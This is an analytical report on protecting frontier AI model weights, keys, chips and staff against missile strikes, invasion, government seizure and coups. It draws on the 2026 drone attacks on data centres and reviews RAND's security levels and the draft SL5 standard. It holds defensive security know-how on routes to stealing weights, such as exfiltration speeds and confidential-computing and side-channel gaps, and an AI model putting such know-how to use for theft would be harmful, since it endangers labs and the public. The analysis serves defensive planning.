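# Protecting frontier AI weights and labs in war, invasion or state collapse

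## What a lab holds and how war threatens it

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains frontier models, which are AI models at least as capable as the best of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. These companies already spend heavily on defence against hackers, spies and dishonest employees. Planning for war covers other events, in which a missile hits the data centre, an army captures it, a government takes over the company, or soldiers loyal to a coup arrive at the gate. Someone has to decide beforehand what the company would copy, move, hand over or destroy.

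Hardly anyone has written about this problem as a whole. Research on AI security mostly covers theft over a network, while histories of protecting industry in wartime mostly cover heavy machinery. A lab has both model weights, which can be stolen over a network, and heavy equipment, and the two need different protection.

### The inventory

| Asset | Size | Can someone copy it? | Time to replace | Use to a captor |
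|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Terabytes | Yes, in minutes or hours | None if a copy survives; otherwise months of training | Run the model, strip its safeguards, sell it |
| Encryption keys | A few dozen bytes | Yes, at once | Seconds for a new key; never for the last key to old data | Unlock whatever the key protects |
| Code and algorithmic insights | From a few lines to a large codebase, plus what people remember | Yes, even by talking | Hours for code with a backup; perhaps years for unwritten know-how | Train better models of its own |
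| Training data | Probably tens of terabytes or more | Yes | Weeks or months for most of it | Train models, read any private material |
| AI accelerators | Up to hundreds of thousands of chips | No | Months or years | Run or train any model |
| People | Hundreds or thousands of staff | No | Years for the most specialised | Question, coerce or employ them |

The replacement times are rough judgements, since nobody seems to have measured them for a lab that lost everything at once.

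Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Together with the software that runs them, they are enough to use the model. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on one commercial drive. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, puts frontier models in the terabyte range and cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense and, according to RAND, needs only the model's architecture, which is the structure into which the numbers fit, and computing power to run the model. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights, and RAND estimates that the computing power costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words).

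Researchers disagree about how much stolen weights would be worth to a captor. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, warned that theft could erase years of advantage and that thieves could strip out a model's safeguards. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, accepts the point about safeguards, but doubts that a state could profit by selling public access to a stolen model, and thinks weights reveal little about how their owner trained them. Weights are also worth less if freely downloadable models trail the frontier by only a few months. He thinks the best prize is an unreleased model that speeds up AI research itself. That seems right, and it means that a lab's most sensitive asset may be a model the public doesn't know about.

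Algorithmic insights are the knowledge of how to train and run strong models. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, found that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, a rival whose methods are two years out of date needs about eight times as much computing power for the same result, and a captor who learns the newer methods can close that gap without buying more chips. The insights are found in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. A speaker in the talk *Security*, published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, pointed out that such a secret can be a couple of lines of code.

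Training data matters less than its size suggests. RAND repeated a rumour that GPT-4's training data exceeded ten terabytes, but noted that developers often scrape such data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers. A lab that lost its data could rebuild most of it, and whoever seized the lab could have collected much of it anyway.

AI accelerators, the specialised chips on which models train and run, cannot be copied onto a drive as weights can. A frontier developer uses clusters of hundreds of thousands of them, according to Grunewald and Brass Gershovich's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (2026), stresses that the data centres that house them are large, immobile and slow to replace. Some owners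 cannot easily replace the chips either. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit data centres where the Russian company Yandex ran its supercomputers on American-designed Nvidia chips, and Russia will struggle to get more.

Protecting staff is a reason to plan in its own right. Staff also appear in the inventory because they carry the insights and some of them can give others access. The group with direct access to the weights can be small. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, said in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that most work in a lab does not require such access. Some of the experts RAND interviewed wanted to cut the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

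### Why weights are unlike a factory or a stock of uranium

When an army captures a factory, the owner loses it. If the owner's side retakes the town, it gets the building back, perhaps damaged. Enriched uranium is easier to carry off, but inspectors can weigh what remains and compare it with the records to work out how much is missing.

None of this holds for weights. A copy leaves the original where it was, so the owner may not notice the theft. Copies can be in five countries at once. If a captor hands the drives back under a peace agreement, the owner still can't tell what the captor kept. Leading models have already leaked, and nobody could undo the leaks. RAND counted one such leak for certain and perhaps a second, citing reports of a Meta model that leaked in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

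Model weights are hard to steal covertly because they are so large. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich call them uniquely defensible, since nobody can memorise terabytes or read them out over the telephone, and a transfer that large is hard to hide. This protection lasts only while the owner controls the network and the building. Two terabytes take about 27 minutes to cross a ten-gigabit-per-second link, and an occupying force has no need to hide the transfer and can also carry the drives out.

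Physical capture can also give an attacker the hardware to run the stolen weights, an advantage over hacking that the literature on theft mostly overlooks. A hacker must find accelerators elsewhere, while a force that takes a working data centre intact may find the weights, software, chips and some of the engineers on one site. It would still need electricity, cooling and people able to run the data centre, and an army cannot count on any of these in a war zone.

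### Encryption, and where it stops

Encryption scrambles data with a key, a short secret number, so that only someone with the key can unscramble it. Encryption at rest protects stored files, so a soldier who pulls an encrypted drive out of a rack cannot read it without the key. The key may be only 32 bytes long, which makes it as easy to copy or lose as a password. Destroying every copy of the key to make the data unreadable is called cryptographic erasure.

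The weights are harder to protect while the model is running. To produce each word of an answer, the accelerators multiply numbers from the user's request by the weights, and ordinary chips cannot do useful arithmetic on encrypted numbers. So the server fetches the encrypted file, obtains the key, decrypts the weights and loads them into the accelerators' memory, where they normally stay readable for as long as the model is serving users. A captor who finds the machines switched off and the keys elsewhere gets only encrypted files, but machines that are still running hold the weights in readable form.

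Confidential computing is an attempt to close this gap with hardware that isolates data while it is in use, so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. RAND's experts agreed in 2024 that this would be a major improvement, but RAND judged it not yet ready for production. *CloakLM* (2026) reports that weights still lie unencrypted in accelerator memory during use, because encrypting that memory would slow the system too much. However, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes newer hardware that keeps weights encrypted in the accelerator's memory and on the links between chips, which the researchers got to run at close to normal speed.

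Even if the more optimistic account is correct, it concerns a cloud operator or another tenant who might peek at the data. An enemy state that had captured the machines and could study them in a laboratory for a year would be harder to defend against. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich think today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against side-channel attacks, in which someone measures a chip's power use or radio emissions to work out the keys inside. A cautious planner would rely on confidential computing only to delay the enemy after a capture.

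### Confidentiality and availability

Security specialists distinguish confidentiality, which means keeping an asset from others, from availability, which means keeping it usable by its owner. An extra copy helps availability but can harm confidentiality.

Storing extra copies of a lab's weights makes it more likely that at least one survives a war, but it also gives thieves more chances to find a badly guarded copy. In an example with invented numbers, a lab keeps its only copy at home, where in a given year of war there is a 5% chance that a strike destroys the site and a separate 5% chance that someone steals the weights. The lab then puts a second copy in a data centre abroad, with the same risks. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing every copy to strikes falls from 5% to 0.25%, while the chance of theft from at least one site rises from 5% to 9.75%.

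Keeping copies of data at other sites protects against loss. After Iranian drones damaged Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, Amazon could not restore data that customers had stored only at two of the sites, but most customers recovered from backups or copies elsewhere. Copies also increase the risk of theft. RAND points out that even weights behind excellent defences can be stolen if a less secure copy exists. Labs routinely face this trade-off on a smaller scale during long training runs, when they save checkpoints, or snapshots of the weights so far, in case a machine fails. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes that a checkpoint is both the means of recovery and a portable copy of the model.

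Encrypting the foreign copy and keeping the key at home helps a good deal, because a thief abroad then gets only scrambled data. But a strike that destroys the only key also makes the backup unusable, so the lab must still protect the key, though it is only 32 bytes while the weights are terabytes.

### Four situations

What a lab should do depends on what the attacker wants and how much warning there is.

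A missile or drone strike takes computing power away from its owner but usually gives the attacker nothing it can use, so the loss is one of availability. Threats can come well before an attack. In October 2026, Iran's security chief said that data centres and undersea cables would be targets if fighting resumed. But any single strike may come with minutes of warning or none, which is too little time to copy terabytes of data, so protection for the weights has to be in place beforehand.

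Invasion and occupation threaten confidentiality too, because the attacker arrives in person and may want the equipment intact. Warning tends to be longer but ambiguous. Russia massed troops around Ukraine for months before February 2022, and many well-informed people doubted until the last days that it would attack. A lab with that much warning has time to move things in stages, if its managers will pay for what may prove a false alarm. Once the invasion begins, the lab may have only hours left to act.

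A government that seizes a lab on its own territory, whether as the company's home government or as the host of a foreign site, generally wants the staff to stay and the models to keep running under new direction. The lab may be warned by a bill in parliament or months of negotiation, or it may have no warning until officials arrive with an order. Wiping a drive before an invading army reaches it is also legally very different from wiping it in front of a lawful official, which may well be a crime.

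Coups depend on surprise, so a lab should expect almost no warning. The plotters may want to use the model to hold power, or may only want to keep it from their rivals. Two groups can then claim to be the government, each with uniforms and paperwork, and the staff have to work out whom to obey. State collapse is slower and less directed. Guards stop getting paid, the electricity fails, and the people who break in may care more about copper and chips than about weights they can't run.

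Real events will mix these situations. Strikes often come before an invasion, and an occupier soon starts issuing orders as a government. A plan built for one situation can therefore do harm in the next. For instance, keeping copies abroad protects well against missile strikes, but the state hosting each copy could seize it.

### The record so far

As of early December 2026, no one is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights by military force. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of weights by any method up to December 2025.

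Newer reports come close to changing this, but do not. In September 2026, American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying abilities from leading American models on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation means training a new model on another model's answers, which requires no access to the weights. In November, Fireworks AI, which runs models for other businesses, said an intrusion had exposed some customers' "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Fireworks is not a frontier lab, and investigators blamed criminals who were after money, according to Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026).

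A lack of public reports is weak evidence that a lab has not been hacked. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) shows that the law does not always oblige a company to report a breach, and Grunewald and Brass Gershovich note that OpenAI chose not to tell the authorities about a significant one in 2023. A lack of reports is stronger evidence that no army has stormed a data centre, because such an attack would be hard to hide. It would be much harder to find out what the troops copied once inside.

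## Attacks on data centres in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine

In 2026, Iran, Russia and Ukraine all attacked data centres from the air. These strikes are the best evidence so far on how data centres fail, how long repairs take and which precautions save the data.

### The Iranian strikes of March 2026

Before dawn on 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian Shahed drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* by RUSI, a British defence think tank. Shaheds are cheap aircraft that fly into a target and explode. The data centres belonged to Amazon Web Services, which rents computing to other companies. Debris from another strike damaged a third Amazon site, in Bahrain.

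Amazon divides each of its regions into availability zones, which are separate data centres with their own power, cooling and networks, so that customers can carry on if one zone fails. Iranian drones struck two of the three zones in the UAE and disrupted about 60 Amazon services, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) lists outages in banking, payments, delivery apps and business software.

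Servers that no drone hit could still lose power or get wet. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut the power, fire-suppression systems soaked equipment, and local fire crews switched off mains power and the generators while they fought the fires.

On 15 September, after six months of work, Amazon gave up trying to recover some of the data from its Gulf data centres hit by Iranian strikes. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) quotes the company's notice that it could not restore anything held only in one of the UAE zones. *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (Geo News, 2026) reports that Amazon had also "exhausted every option" for data that customers had not moved out of Bahrain before the region went offline. Amazon has three sites in Bahrain and wrote off whatever existed only in that region, so the Council on Foreign Relations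 understates the loss when it describes it as affecting two facilities.

Bahrain matters more for planning backups. Amazon said the damage there spanned several zones and exceeded what its multi-zone services can withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). Reports in March had mentioned problems in only one Bahraini zone, so either the first assessment was too low or more damage followed. Amazon keeps the zones of a region within about 100 kilometres of each other. That distance protects against a fire or a local power cut, but Shahed drones can fly more than a thousand kilometres. A customer with a copy in every Bahraini zone could have lost every copy.

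Some customers recovered by copying out data they could still reach after the strikes. Amazon had urged customers in the first days to back up critical data and move to other regions. Some customers therefore had time to act after the first strike, though a lab would be unwise to rely on it.

About a month after the attacks on Amazon, another attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai. Iran then declared eighteen large technology companies military targets, including Microsoft, Google and Meta. Two professors at the US Naval War College describe both events in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point.

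### Russia and Ukraine

Russia stepped up its attacks on Ukrainian data centres in mid-September 2026. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, interprets the campaign as a search for "alternative defeat mechanisms" after setbacks at the front, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure*. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *Kyiv internet providers report major outages after Russian attacks damage data centers* that drones damaged several sites in Kyiv on 23 September and about 100,000 households had trouble with their internet connections. One provider, Utels, had its core equipment in a damaged data centre but reconnected most customers within about two hours.

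Backup sites limited the damage when Russian forces hit two companies' data centres in Kyiv on 25 September. One strike hit the office building that housed a Datagroup data centre, and the company said it kept every service running from backup sites, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). Russian forces also hit a Cosmonova data centre that day and again the next morning. The second strike knocked out the core of the network, and Cosmonova closed the site for good, according to a Ukrainian news report, h.ua's *Удари по дата-центрах Києва* (2026). Three television channels lost their broadcast signal, but the customers' data survived because Cosmonova kept copies elsewhere and could move its services there. The repeat strike also shows that staff who go back into a damaged site for equipment may be inside when another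 drone hits.

Ukraine answered in October with attacks on five Russian data centres in eleven days. Ukrainian drones hit three sites of the technology company Yandex, at Sasovo on 8 October, Kaluga on 9 October and Vladimir on 11 October. On 14 October they hit a site at Balakovo belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and on 18 October they hit one near St Petersburg that serves the social network VKontakte. The dates are from Fortune's *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026). Yandex and Sberbank are Russia's two leading AI developers.

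The fire at Sasovo halted the whole site and took down one zone of Yandex's cloud. According to The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days* (2026), Yandex told customers to move their work to its other zones while restricting the creation of new virtual machines, which customers would have needed for the move. A day later, drones disabled several modules at the Kaluga site. People across Russia reported trouble with banking, online shopping, maps and taxis, and some courts reportedly postponed hearings.

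Yandex had rehearsed the loss of one of its six data centres, but Ukraine hit three in four days. This is a problem for any plan that treats the risks to different sites as independent. In the earlier invented example, a second copy cut the chance of losing everything to strikes from 5% to 0.25%, because each site faced a separate 5% risk. But if the whole 5% comes from a single enemy who can and would strike both sites, the chance of losing both is still 5%, and the second copy only adds another place to steal from. A backup helps most where the same enemy cannot strike, or would not dare to. Russia made this hard for Yandex by requiring companies to keep data inside the country, whereas Ukraine had put critical data on servers in allied states.

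The Yandex sites housed all three of the company's working supercomputers, two of them at Sasovo. Yandex had said earlier that they ran on Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. By 14 October neither Yandex nor Sberbank had said whether the strikes damaged any supercomputers, according to *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters story published by KSL. Internet activist Mikhail Klimarev's claim that the strikes set Russia far behind in the AI race is therefore an inference from the machines' location. His point about the difficulty of replacing them is better supported, because sanctions force Russian buyers to find a seller willing to take the risk and then import chips at high cost through indirect routes.

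The Balakovo data centre was still under construction. Russian state media had said it would host the country's biggest supercomputer, due to start work in 2027. Sberbank reported no disruption. This may simply be because few people depended on an unfinished data centre, although some Russian commentators concluded that Sberbank's sites were better protected than Yandex's.

Outsiders should be cautious about owners' statements on damage. VKontakte's parent company said its services were working as usual after the strike of 18 October. The monitoring group NetBlocks measured the company's connectivity at 56% of normal, although nobody had established that the strike was the cause (Antoniuk, 2026, *Russian social media giant VK faces disruptions after data center drone strike*).

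Fortune reported that most experts expected repairs in Russia to take months, if not years, but they made that forecast within weeks of the attacks. Amazon's experience is better evidence of how long repairs take. Amazon is one of the richest companies in the world and no sanctions stop it from buying equipment, yet after six months it was still trying to restore two of its UAE zones.

### What the attackers wanted

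All of these attacks were meant to disable, punish or frighten. None of the reports mentions troops, stolen drives or an attempt to get at model weights.

Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it attacked Amazon because the company supported the American military, according to Haranas. The Iranian news agency Fars said the strike in Bahrain was meant "to identify the role of these centers" in the enemy's military and intelligence work. Perhaps Iran hoped to see which American systems faltered. RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether any military work ran at the sites, and suggests that Iran wanted to scare investors away from the Gulf, disrupt ordinary life and possibly, with luck, do some military damage.

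Kahn reports that the American military uses Amazon's cloud and runs Anthropic's model Claude on it for some intelligence work. Nobody has said publicly whether the strikes affected any of this. If a lab rents its computing, an enemy may bomb the building it uses because of another tenant or the landlord's nationality. Cloud companies do not publish who their customers are or where each one's work runs, so an attacker who wanted to spare a civilian tenant could not easily do so. A lab can at least insist on knowing which buildings hold its weights.

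The capture of an AI data centre is still only a forecast. The Modern War Institute article suggests that seizing AI data centres intact could become a task for Chinese forces invading Taiwan, where companies are building such sites in the south. An attacker with that aim would avoid bombing them, so a data centre that drones have not hit may be one the enemy wants to capture. The attacks of 2026 are therefore evidence about whether data centres can stay in service, but not about how well encryption, guards or plans for wiping drives would work once soldiers are in the building.

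### Why these sites are hard to defend

Data centres have averaged about 100,000 square feet, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and the sites that train frontier models can be far bigger. The Kaluga campus covers 1.4 million square feet, as Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* reports. The original plan for the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi was for a ten-square-mile site.

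Data centres cannot be moved out of danger and are hard to hide. A data centre cannot leave its grid connection when a threat appears, whereas an air force can fly its bombers to another base. Commercial satellites routinely photograph data centres, and building them produces planning documents. The Insider reports that on 8 October the independent outlet Verstka found Yandex had blurred its four cloud data centres on its own map service. Ukraine still hit the one in Kaluga a day later. The Kaluga city administration had published the date when the site's first phase opened.

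A data centre's weakest parts are often outside the main building. Chillers and generators usually stand in the open, where a drone with a fairly light load of explosives can do lasting damage to them. Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which chillers and fans must remove. A rack of AI accelerators can draw more than 100 kilowatts, against 5 to 15 for a rack of ordinary processors, so the machines have to shut down very quickly if cooling stops. Kahn quotes Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, who pointed out that disabling only part of the cooling can shut down a whole site.

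Attacks on the power supply can also disrupt a data centre. In the October attack near St Petersburg, drones also struck a 330-kilovolt substation next to the data centre, and parts of the city lost electricity, according to h.ua's *У ніч проти 18 жовтня безпілотники масовано атакували Санкт-Петербург і Ленінградську область* (2026). Generators can replace the lost power while their fuel lasts, unless the fire brigade turns them off, as it did in the Gulf.

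All this makes it much easier to stop a lab from running its models than to destroy the weights, since an encrypted copy can be kept on a shelf without cooling and takes up hardly any space.

### Dispersal, burial and air defence

Nobody seems to have published the cost of protecting a frontier-scale data centre against drones and missiles, so the comparison below relies on engineering judgement and the general economics of air defence.

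Dispersal means spreading the work over several sites so that no single strike stops it. Dispersing stored weights is cheap because a copy takes up only a few terabytes, but dispersing computing power is expensive because every site needs its own grid connection, cooling, guards and technicians. Serving users is easier to disperse than training, because each copy of the model works independently. The accelerators in a training run constantly exchange data, so long distances between them mean more expensive links or slower progress. Each site that runs the model also needs the weights, so protecting against strikes this way increases the risk of theft. If all the sites are within range of the same enemy, the lab may pay for the extra buildings and still lose them together, as Yandex nearly did.

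Burying a data centre shields its servers with rock or thick concrete, and companies in Norway, Sweden and Switzerland already run data centres in old mines and bunkers. But a buried site still needs power lines from outside, and chillers or cooling towers that reach the open air to release its heat. A site the size of Kaluga, running at its design load of 63 megawatts, gives off about that much heat, and the largest AI campuses will give off many times more. An attacker who hits the cooling equipment or power lines can still shut the site down, though the chips and data underground would probably survive. Burial can therefore turn a permanent loss into an outage of weeks or months. Digging space for a whole campus would be slow and very expensive, but any frontier lab should be able to afford a small vault under an existing site, with room for encrypted copies of the weights and the equipment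 that guards the keys.

Air defence can stop both drones and missiles. Chris McGuire, a former White House technology official, suggested in remarks reported by Kahn that companies building in the Middle East might need missile defence on their data centres. In practice they would have to ask a government for it, and governments are short of it. The war with Iran depleted American stocks of Patriot interceptors, and Ukraine has too few to protect its power grid. Nick Reiners of the consultancy Eurasia Group told the Associated Press, for the article in Fortune, that Russia is a big country without enough air defence to cover it. Prices also favour the attacker, since by common public estimates a Shahed drone costs some tens of thousands of dollars and a Patriot interceptor about four million. Guns and interceptor drones are a better defence against slow drones, and Ukraine builds interceptor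 drones for a few thousand dollars each.

Even good air defence lets some drones through. The governor of the region around St Petersburg claimed that defenders shot down 126 drones in the October attack (he gave 57 and 95 in other messages), but the data centre was still hit. If twenty drones head for one site and defenders have an independent 95% chance of stopping each one, the chance that at least one arrives is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With a 99% interception rate, it is still 18%. A refinery or an airfield can withstand a single small hit more easily than a data centre whose chillers stand in a row beside it.

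Other anti-drone measures are cheaper but more limited, and none would stop a ballistic missile. Jammers can block a drone's satellite navigation or its link to a pilot, but they do little against a drone that steers by its own camera or gyroscopes. They can also interfere with the site's own communications, and many countries forbid private companies to use them. Nets, steel cages and concrete walls need no permission beyond a building permit. Ukraine has put up such barriers around its power transformers. Chillers are harder to protect because they need a free flow of air, but walls between the units can stop one explosion from wrecking the whole row.

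Given these limits, a lab should first spend on encrypted copies of the weights, stored outside the likely enemy's reach, with the keys protected separately. It should then add spare chillers and transformers, walls around exposed equipment, and fire suppression that does not soak the servers, and agree with the local fire brigade on when to cut the power. Most labs should leave interceptors to the state. Owners in Russia have another reason to protect their sites. According to KSL, a decree of August 2026 allows the state to take over the administration of poorly protected facilities, so an owner there can lose control of a site before it is attacked.

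### Insurance and the choice of location

Insuring data centres in the Gulf has become more expensive since the war began, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, which gives no figure. As a hypothetical example, if the yearly premium for war damage on a $10 billion campus rose from 0.1% to 1% of its value, it would go from $10 million to $100 million. Spending several million on walls and spare chillers would then look cheap, provided the insurer lowered the premium in return. However, an insurance payout cannot move a company up the queue for accelerators or restore lost weights that were stored in only one place.

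Stargate UAE, a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi that would be the largest AI facility outside the United States, is the clearest sign of second thoughts about location. Iran has threatened it by name. The Council on Foreign Relations, citing a September Reuters report, says the project is under review. OpenAI was due to be the first tenant and eventually use a fifth of the capacity, but it had not signed a lease by mid-September, according to a news article that a forum user, BenLurkin (2026), reposted as *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone*. Both reports rely on unnamed sources. Deals of this size can stall for many reasons, but the drone attacks probably played a part.

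Other investors have stayed. Amazon says it is replacing its damaged equipment in Bahrain and the UAE, and the governments of Saudi Arabia and Oman are committing to multi-gigawatt data centres of their own. Cheap energy and plentiful capital still draw companies to the region. Companies are also building in Norway, Sweden and Finland, where the climate keeps cooling costs down, but the Modern War Institute article warns that Russia may find ways to threaten data centres in the far north of Europe.

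## What current security frameworks cover and what they leave out

Planners reading the published guidance on protecting frontier AI after the attacks of 2026 will find detailed advice on hackers, spies and dishonest employees, but very little on what staff should do if an army is an hour away.

### Five security levels and 38 attack vectors

RAND's 2024 report on model weights sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and defines a security level to stop each class. Later standards use this scale. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior people from frontier labs and six national security officials.

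| Level | Attacker it should stop | Scale of one operation | Some of the added measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs, backup tools |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, guards at data centres |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and dishonest insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or one insider with access | Central storage of weights, monitoring for insider threats |
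| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. In 2024 RAND judged that no lab could yet reach SL5, and that getting there would probably take help from the national security community.

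The report also lists 38 attack vectors, which are ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights. Many are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting outdated software or stealing passwords. Others are specific to AI, like distillation. The rest include eavesdropping, tampering with suppliers' products, bribing or blackmailing staff, and getting into the building. RAND found that attackers had already used the vast majority of them in the real world.

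RAND limited the report to the theft or copying of weights. It left out availability and how to limit the harm after a theft, though it acknowledged that both matter. This scope affects the advice. SL3 calls for central storage of the weights, and SL5 puts security well ahead of availability and rules out any system for retrieving a lost key. These precautions make sense against a spy, but a lab that followed them to the letter might enter a war with all its copies in one or two buildings and no way to recover a lost key.

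### Armed break-ins and military takeovers

Two of the 38 vectors involve force. One is an armed break-in, in which trained agents drug or attack the guards to get past them. RAND's example is the fourth break-in in two years at a Chicago data centre, in which the attackers incapacitated a guard and took server equipment worth thousands of dollars.

As an example of a military takeover, RAND cites the 2021 coup in Myanmar, when the army sent soldiers into data centres across the country and held resisting employees at gunpoint. It also mentions the attack on a Ukrainian nuclear power plant, and suggests that foreign armies could attack AI sites if the models become important enough to national security.

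The experts scored each vector from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high) for each class of attacker. These are the scores RAND gives for the two violent vectors, with three others for comparison:

| Attack | Amateur | Professional hacker | Syndicate or insider | State agency | Top-priority state operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
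| Direct physical access | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Extortion of staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Tricking staff into giving access | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

RAND gives a military takeover a score of only 2 because the score reflects an attacker's willingness to go ahead as well as its ability. RAND says that overrunning a commercial data centre would not be too difficult for an organisation with the troops, but expects a takeover to be enormously costly and to provoke retaliation.

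That is a peacetime judgement. Once two states are at war, the attacker has already accepted most of the consequences of using force, and taking a data centre in its army's path adds few more. The 2 therefore doesn't measure the chance that a site survives, or falls, once troops are nearby. The scores are also rough averages of expert opinion, and the experts disagreed much more about physical attacks than about hacking.

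RAND also used the scores to help decide which defences belong at which level. It generally adds a measure against an attack at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1, so a lab would start defending against armed break-ins at SL4 and against military takeovers only at SL5. The overview of SL5 lists heavier guarding, frequent inspection of devices and personal protection for executives. These would help against a small raid, but the overview doesn't cover what staff should do with the weights once an army has beaten the guards.

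Most of RAND's analysis assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights in secret. RAND also warns that companies will find it significantly harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for cyber or physical operations on their own soil. Locked racks and background checks do little against officials who can order the guards to stand aside. They also do little at a company's site abroad, where the host state controls the police, the power grid and the telephone lines.

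The list of attack vectors includes one in which a company's own leaders agree to give access. The example is Carnivore, a tool the FBI used with court authorisation around 2000 to monitor internet traffic. But the security levels do little to help a company that receives such an order, because its managers must decide whether to obey before any guard or lock matters.

### The draft SL5 standard

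In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues at the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded a year earlier, published a draft standard for the top level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. The aim is that by 2028 or 2029, labs will be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The first draft therefore concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chips. The group's other planned products include a roadmap for reaching SL5, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

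The draft requires the most sensitive models to be developed, trained and used internally on an isolated network with no internet connection. This network can connect several buildings, even in different cities, over encrypted links. Traffic on each link passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic.

The network contains weight enclaves, the only places where systems may access the weights of those models. Each enclave must be in a single building. Only code that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed may run there, and researchers cannot write and run code interactively. A lab can have several enclaves but may not connect them directly by network.

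Hardware also caps how fast data can leave an enclave. Thiergart and colleagues say each lab should set the limit according to the size of its models. At one megabit per second, for example, two terabytes of weights would take about six months to leave, compared with 27 minutes at ten gigabits per second. The cap slows a theft even if nobody notices it, but it would also stop the owner from sending the weights to safety over the network. Larger transfers have to go by hand, on encrypted drives.

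Two people must approve any sensitive operation on the weights, and at least one must be a custodian from the most heavily vetted group of staff. Two authorised people must also be present in the secure area at all times, and anyone without the top clearance needs an escort. These rules make it harder for one bribed or blackmailed employee to do much damage, but they could cause trouble in a war, because a curfew or a blocked road might leave only one custodian on site. The US government control on which the two-person rule is based advises organisations to consider the risk of requiring two people when public safety calls for an immediate response. The draft does not say who could approve an exception.

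The buildings follow American rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell with almost no windows, and shielding keeps radio signals from leaking out. People enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors. Someone must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if sensitive material is outside approved containers, or within 15 minutes if it is locked away. The draft does not say how many people must respond or how they should be armed. Two guards could meet the time limit and might well catch a burglar, but they could not stop a platoon.

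### What happens if the building is lost

The March draft has no provision for evacuating a site, destroying the weights on command or continuing to operate after losing a building. The closest it comes is an optional measure in which accelerators erase their data when they detect tampering. Thiergart and colleagues name availability as one of their three objectives, alongside confidentiality and integrity (keeping data free from unauthorised changes), but they do little to pursue it beyond advising labs to have more than one supplier. They list backup arrangements for the encryption devices as an open question.

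The draft is intentionally incomplete. It adds to a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and covers ten of the catalogue's twenty families of controls. Later versions will build on existing rules for sensitive government computing. The draft omits contingency planning, which includes backups and alternative sites, but the finished standard will probably cover it.

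Contingency planning of that kind would help a lab if a missile destroyed its data centre. It would help less if an invader were about to seize the building, because a backup elsewhere does not stop the invader from copying what is still in the building. The lab would also have to move its staff and dispose of the weights left behind, and the rules on backups would not specify when to start.

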